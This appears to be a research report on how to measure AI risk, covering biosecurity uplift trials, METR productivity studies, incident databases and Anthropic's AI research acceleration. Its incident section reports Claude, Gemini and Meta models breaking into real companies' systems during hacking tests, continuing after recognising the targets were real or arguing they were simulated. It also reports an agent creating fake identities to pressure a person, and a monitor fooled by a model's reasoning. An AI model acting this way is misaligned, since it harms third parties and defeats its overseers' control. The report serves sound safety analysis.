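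A benchmark has no control group of people working without the model, so it can't measure how much the model helps. Suppose 30 percent of people complete a task with a model's help. The model matters a great deal if only 5 percent can complete the task alone, but hardly at all if 28 percent can.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous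 requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks were a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

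The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside forecasters also expected too many people to succeed. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27 percent, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial is strong evidence against a success rate that high, but it doesn't rule out that a model could double a low success rate.

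The secondary results were more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, but this fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but one significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

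### Trials of written and computer-based work

Uplift looks much larger when participants work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the benchmarks, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

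The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The study also resembles an ordinary benchmark, because a novice who copies a model's correct answer gets the same score as one who understands it. Models working alone often did better than novices using them.

In developers' own trials, participants have mostly written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it covered.

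*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also includes two Anthropic trials that found no clear uplift, one that tested the older Claude 3 with 30 experts and one with eight people in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in written plans contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, so a small, quick trial has already helped prompt precautions before a release.

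Small trials can also give puzzling results. In 2026, Anthropic ran one trial of Claude Mythos Preview on virology protocols and another on catastrophic scenarios. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, or the difference may be due to chance.

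The choice of control group affects what a trial measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares people who used Beam, the developer's new model, with people who used Kimi K3, an existing model, rather than with people who had only the internet. This tests whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. Reflection describes the trial as small and not statistically significant, with no laboratory work. Even a large trial of this design could miss a gradual rise in risk. If each of ten successive models raised people's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one, that chance would rise 2.6-fold in total.

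### Why the results differ

| Trial | What participants had to produce | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Finished laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers and computer code | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | A written plan | 2.53 times the uplift-trial score |
| UK AI Security Institute | A written laboratory protocol | Almost 5 times as likely to be feasible |

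The last row comes from Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The table suggests that AI helps novices much more with writing than with laboratory work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similar conclusion. The obvious explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a cell culture should look like.

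Many participants failed at planning as well as at the lab work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what SecureBio and RAND, a research organization, found in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 percent among the 29 with a workable plan, rather than 21 percent among all 56. The other participants might have done worse at that stage even with a good plan, so 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general.

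Many of the failures therefore began at a computer, where the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could show more uplift even if the participants were no more skilled at laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute has already reported, according to Transformer, that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest routes require only basic laboratory skills.

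Differences in model generation can't explain the gap between the two largest studies, since participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The time allowed may explain some of it. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, enough for people without AI to catch up by trial and error. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, but a count of who had finished by the end only partly reflects that advantage.

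The participants may also have used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find what went wrong. But people who used AI more were no better at growing cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. If so, trials with novices understate how much AI could help the people who are closest to being able to cause harm.

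### METR's trials of software developers

Users' own estimates of how much a model helped them can't safely replace a control group. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

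METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table uses estimates from METR (2026), an update on that work. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
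| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change of sign suggests AI had become more useful, but both later intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

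Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimate. This problem will grow as people come to depend on AI, because it will be hardest to find a control group for the best tools.

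METR plans shorter, more intensive trials and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It also uses surveys, which METR (2026) calls a flawed but useful complement because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise. Self-reports can be badly wrong, as in the 2025 trial, where developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed were off by 39 percentage points and had the wrong sign.

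### The dispute over capability as a proxy for harm

Even an accurate measurement of uplift doesn't show how much harm a model will cause. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against what defenses. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, and mail filters may do more to stop the fraud than changing the model would. On this view, capability is a poor proxy for harm, and society should put much of its effort into defenses outside the model.

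Biology evaluations are open to the same criticism. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far their measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In its trial, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. The trial supports a claim about novices doing laboratory tasks with 2025 models, but not one about how likely an attack is.

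Defenses can greatly change an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of completing the technical work from 5 to 20 percent, while new screening of DNA orders stops 90 percent of attackers regardless of their skill. The overall chance of success falls to 2 percent, below the original 5 percent. If the screening later lapses, the chance rises to 20 percent with no change in the model's test scores.

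Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about the level of risk, which nobody can determine from a test score, but less convincing as a reason to ignore rising scores. Defenses can take years to build, while new models appear every few months. So until defenses improve, a more capable model makes an attacker who can use it more likely to succeed.

Active Site's main result has two limits as evidence for skeptics' view that high scores mean little in practice. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were already months old when the results appeared in February 2026. It also measured an average over ordinary novices, which is a poor guide to what rare, unusually skilled users could do. If one person in 1,000 could get far more out of a model than everyone else, a group of 77 would have only a 7 percent chance of including such a person, while a service with a million users would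 have about 1,000 of them.

### What a trial can calibrate, and when

A trial is most useful for setting the numbers in a risk model. Active Site's control group provided a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. The trial's pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the control group's 6.6 percent success rate by these figures gives about 9 percent with AI, with a range from 5 to 16 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. An analyst could use that range for the laboratory step and estimate separately how likely an attacker is to obtain the materials.

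A series of trials could also show what a benchmark score means. In 2025, models that outscored experts gave novices little measurable help in finishing laboratory work. If a later trial found a gain of 15 percentage points, researchers could see which benchmark scores had risen between the two trials and use those scores to judge new models. They would need to choose the benchmarks carefully, because Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, though some hard ones still distinguish between models. The trial results would also affect risk estimates. Parry and colleagues found that a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial would roughly double forecasters' estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak.

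But a rigorous trial rarely finishes in time to warn about the model it tests. METR's post on lessons from the Active Site trial (2026) reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. For example, SecureBio's testers got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and the model came out on November 17 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Those 22 days would not have covered half of Active Site's laboratory sessions, let alone recruitment and analysis.

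The same post proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. Developers would have safeguards ready to tighten as soon as a trial showed a serious effect. This works only if the developer still controls the model when the results arrive, which rules out open-weight models.

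## Incidents, near misses and misuse records

Once a model is in use, evidence about its risks can come from real events as well as from trials with volunteers. Developers catch people misusing the model, companies report break-ins, and occasionally a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Each of these events lags the capability that made it possible, but it can still come before something worse. If a criminal uses a model to break into the computers at a dentist's office, the break-in is a lagging indicator of the model's hacking skill but a leading indicator of break-ins at hospitals, provided that hospitals have the same weaknesses and someone learns of the first break-in in time to fix them.

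A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't. It can give the same warning as a serious incident, with much less harm.

### The safety triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that they could forecast major injuries by counting less serious accidents, and that preventing minor accidents of any kind would make major injuries rarer.

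National figures don't fit a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, private employers recorded 3.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2009 and 2.8 in 2019, a fall of about a fifth. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both years. The low injury rate at the Texas City refinery also didn't indicate the risk of an explosion, because most injuries there had unrelated causes.

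The triangle is more useful when the small events involve the same steps as the large one. For example, a model that enters a stranger's network during a test has completed much of a serious attack. Insulting a customer involves none of those steps, so even a large number of insults would not be evidence about hacking.

### Sources and their blind spots

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database, public since 2020, largely from news stories. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both depend on what reporters hear about, so they may have dozens of articles about a fake video of a celebrity and none about a quiet theft of data.

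Analysts can estimate how much incident databases miss by comparing two of them. Suppose one lists 60 incidents and another lists 50, with 30 in common. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents, so it probably contains about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 100. Together the two list 80, so about 20 are missing from both. This assumes the databases collect incidents independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low.

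Developers' threat reports describe misuse that the developers caught themselves. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. According to the report, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Such reports contain details that newspapers could not get, but each developer sees only its own models and chooses which cases to publish. If a developer reports five cases one year and ten the next, the increase may mean only that it hired more investigators.

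Usage monitoring, in which software scans conversations for signs of misuse, gives a developer an earlier and fuller record. It can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and the developer can lose track of the customer when someone illegally resells access.

Official breach counts include attacks made with any AI model or with none. They leave out breaches that victims never notice, and they rarely show whether AI was involved.

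### Turning a count into a rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people misuse a model, how many people use it, and how hard someone looks for incidents. A developer can estimate the share of misuse that its monitoring catches by testing it. For example, it could have staff imitate attackers from 100 test accounts and count how many the software flags.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
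| Accounts flagged for attempted attacks | 200 | 600 |
| Active accounts | 10 million | 24 million |
| Flagged accounts per million | 20 | 25 |
| Share of misuse that monitoring catches | 40% | 60% |
| Estimated accounts misusing the model | 500 | 1,000 |
| Estimated misuse per million accounts | 50 | 42 |

The count tripled, but the estimated rate of misuse fell by about a sixth. A developer can use the rate to judge whether its users are becoming more malicious, but the estimated number of misusers, which doubled, matters more to people who defend networks. Both estimates are too low if real attackers hide better than the staff who imitate them.

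### Claude models in real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own test records two days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In August, Anthropic found a seventh such run, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

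All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |
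| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
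| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic was able to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so no breach count would have included them. Anthropic knew about the incidents only because it had kept transcripts and eventually read them.

The January run was a leading indicator that nobody used. The other incidents date from April or later, so if Anthropic had read the run promptly, it would have had about three months to find the open connection before the next incident. Instead, the company found the run seven months after it happened.

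Anthropic's earlier system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models, had already described milder warning signs. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to a computer, and Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing in a business simulation. Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe cases of the same two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way lets the model continue its task). But its audits before release had not revealed that the problems were this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

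Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A database that had listed the case as a "configuration error" in July would have needed to correct the entry six weeks later.

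### How often it happens

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After finding the seventh, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Most of the added transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity to attack anyone, so this much lower rate is less reassuring than it looks.

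The rate is much higher when a model has an opportunity to misbehave. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic cautions that these models may act differently outside a simulation. Still, a company deciding whether to let an agent work unattended on the internet should give more weight to the 30 percent rate than to the rate of one in 69 million.

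### Google, Meta and the UK testers

Meta said on August 6 that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by Irregular and exploited a flaw in another company's service. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that the problem was in the same test environment Anthropic had described.

Google confirmed a similar case on September 18. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run it guessed passwords until one worked, and in two others it used credentials left in public code repositories. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the company did not consider the behavior misalignment. Until then, Google had been one of the few large AI developers that had not disclosed such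 a lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

These disclosures are weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be, because they all involved one company's test environments. But a connection left open by mistake can't explain every case. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unsanctioned action in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

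### What the developers changed

Anthropic published the most detailed changes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single defense, the configuration of the test environment. A security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers must now check the network before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved and tell the model which systems it may attack. Anthropic also added tests of the behavior itself and arranged an independent investigation by METR.

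It then checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new blocking software caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A count of alerts from such a monitor could therefore stay at zero while the behavior it was meant to detect continued.

Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust their procedures. Meta promised an investigation and a report. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems, told the affected parties and added safeguards.

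### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In these tests, most of the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords and exposed credentials. A few months later, attackers were using AI to exploit equally ordinary weaknesses on a large scale.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dates the change to September. The agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

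In November, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free program that uses a language model to carry out an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. According to the alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals were using Artex by August. Some intruders went from choosing a target to controlling a privileged account in under three hours. On December 5, the FBI issued a broader warning about AI-enabled campaigns since at least October. Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI did not identify the agencies attacked. The FBI also did not give the number of incidents.

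The table shows reports of unauthorized access to personal data in Japan, taken from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), with daily rates added.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Breaches affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
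| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and nine times the spring average. The rise may have started before spring. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day.

These figures also allow a small test of the safety triangle. From April to September there were 1,093 reports of breaches affecting up to 100,000 people and 19 of breaches affecting over a million. At that ratio, we would expect about 10 of the largest breaches alongside the 588 smaller ones reported in early October, but there were 22. Small and large breaches rose together, presumably because they shared causes. But both jumped in the same two weeks, so the rise in small breaches left hardly any time to prevent the large ones.

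### How far to trust the Japanese count

The commission's figures are provisional, and it dates each report by when it arrived, not by when the attack happened. The figures leave out reports made through other agencies, such as reports from banks and telecom companies. A company and its contractor may both report the same event.

Double reporting can greatly inflate incident counts. On November 13, an attack on a single service run by the company Plaid caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

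Another count shows a smaller rise. *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, reports 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, up 138 percent from September. That is a 2.3-fold increase in the daily rate, less than half the increase in the commission's figures. Attacks almost certainly rose sharply, but the size of the rise is uncertain by a factor of about two.

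It is harder to judge how much of the rise was due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the news site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's table does not separate those attacks from the rest.

The number of reported attacks could also fall in future while successful attacks increase. The NCSC says today's AI attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that this may change if their makers put more effort into stealth.

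### Estimating the lead time

Several warnings had appeared by September 2026. The table shows the time from each warning to the start of that month, when the rise in Britain began. Japan's jump came in October, so its lead times are one month longer.

| Sign | Date | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro crosses Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold | Spring 2025 | 16 months |
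| Anthropic reports the attack on about 30 organizations | November 2025 | 10 months |
| OpenAI first rates a model High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | 7 months |
| A model first completes a UK cyber range | April 2026 | 5 months |
| The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns of change within months | June 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic discloses the test incidents | July 30, 2026 | 1 month |

The range result is the best starting point for estimating warning time, because the range was the first of these tests to show a model carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network. The rise in Britain came about five months later, and the jump in Japan about six. The FBI's earliest date for criminal use of Artex is four months after the result. A reasonable estimate of the warning time is therefore four to six months.

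Open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which suggests something similar. With that lag, criminals should have been able to download a model with the April ability between August and November.

Several months is long enough to fix known flaws and change weak passwords, but too short for a company that needs a year to replace old systems. Such a company would have had to act on the Gemini alert of 2025. But people may wait for clearer evidence even when they have an early warning. As late as September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

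### Why the timing does not prove the cause

The release of Artex is another plausible explanation for the timing of the rise. Artex came out in July, and criminals were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). If attackers had been waiting for convenient software rather than a better model, the rise would have followed such a release whenever it came, and new attack software would be a better leading indicator than a test score. Both explanations can be true, since Artex needs a capable model to run on.

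Artex's developer withdrew the program on October 8, but people kept using it. A scan found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, and 90 percent of them first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belonged to security researchers, so this count too overstates the number of attackers.

Publicity may explain part of the rise in the Japanese figures, though probably not a fivefold jump in a few weeks. After a summer of alarming news about AI and hacking, more companies may have searched their systems and found intrusions they would otherwise have missed.

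The estimate also depends on choosing the April result after the attacks happened. Someone who picked a different row of the table could defend a lead time of anywhere from one to 16 months. A single rise in attacks is also too little evidence to show how often a completed range leads to real attacks. Investigators could narrow down the cause by recording which model and attack software an intruder used, where the evidence survives. If most of the autumn's attackers used models already available in 2025, the April result can't explain the timing.

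## A case study: AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic

The warning time before the autumn 2026 attacks was short because models were improving quickly. If AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems, other warning times will get shorter too. If an ability reaches criminals after a fixed amount of further progress, rather than a fixed number of months, then doubling the pace would have halved the four to six months of warning in 2026. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers would still need a year, unless AI also sped up that work.

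Faster AI research can therefore be a sign of danger even when results on hacking and biology tests have not changed. In some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

Anthropic is the best-documented case of AI speeding up AI research. In 2026 it published two risk reports that covered the subject, and METR reviewed both. The company also had to describe the same risk to investors before selling shares to the public.

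### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic can reach it in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires three things:

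- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three model generations.

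Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in terms of effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computing power. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. It would grow 81-fold over two such years, so meeting the threshold requires that much growth in one year. A year of 18-fold growth would be only 1.3 times the baseline rate.

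The policy has no lower alert threshold for this risk, though Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. The word "expect" partly makes up for this, because Anthropic can treat the threshold as met before its measurements show a doubling.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for threats, and write risk reports that get outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. It recommends, for example, that a developer show that not even its chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

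### The February report and METR's review

Some signs of acceleration had appeared by November 2025. *wunan's Shortform* quotes METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk on an Anthropic system card from that time. The median estimate among heavy users of the model was that it doubled their output, and Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation. Wijk suspected that the users' estimates were inflated, but he thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

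In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. The argument relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

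METR also had the more basic objection that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but research could speed up a great deal before then. METR asked for better surveys and for other evidence that would provide indicators that were more leading. Anthropic already had some evidence of this kind, since its report also relied on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, though the public could not see that monitoring.

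METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. METR's own tests had since indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The absence of such reports is evidence only after people have used a model for some months. It helped show in May that Opus 4.6 had been safe in this respect, but it couldn't have supported the decision to release the model in February.

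Meanwhile, benchmark scores had begun to rise faster. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Claude Mythos Preview, discusses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By April, growth in the index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the new trend began. The higher figure comes from starting the trend at Opus 4.6. Two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher, a gain that used to take about six months. With so few models on the new trend, one unusually good model could account for much of the speedup.

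### The August report and the factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. It still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this rating as less confident than before, partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated.

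This time Anthropic did cite leading indicators, which suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (report quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite: Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

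In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it suggested that the company was safely below the threshold when the evidence could not show which side it was on.

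### METR's assessment in November

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

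METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

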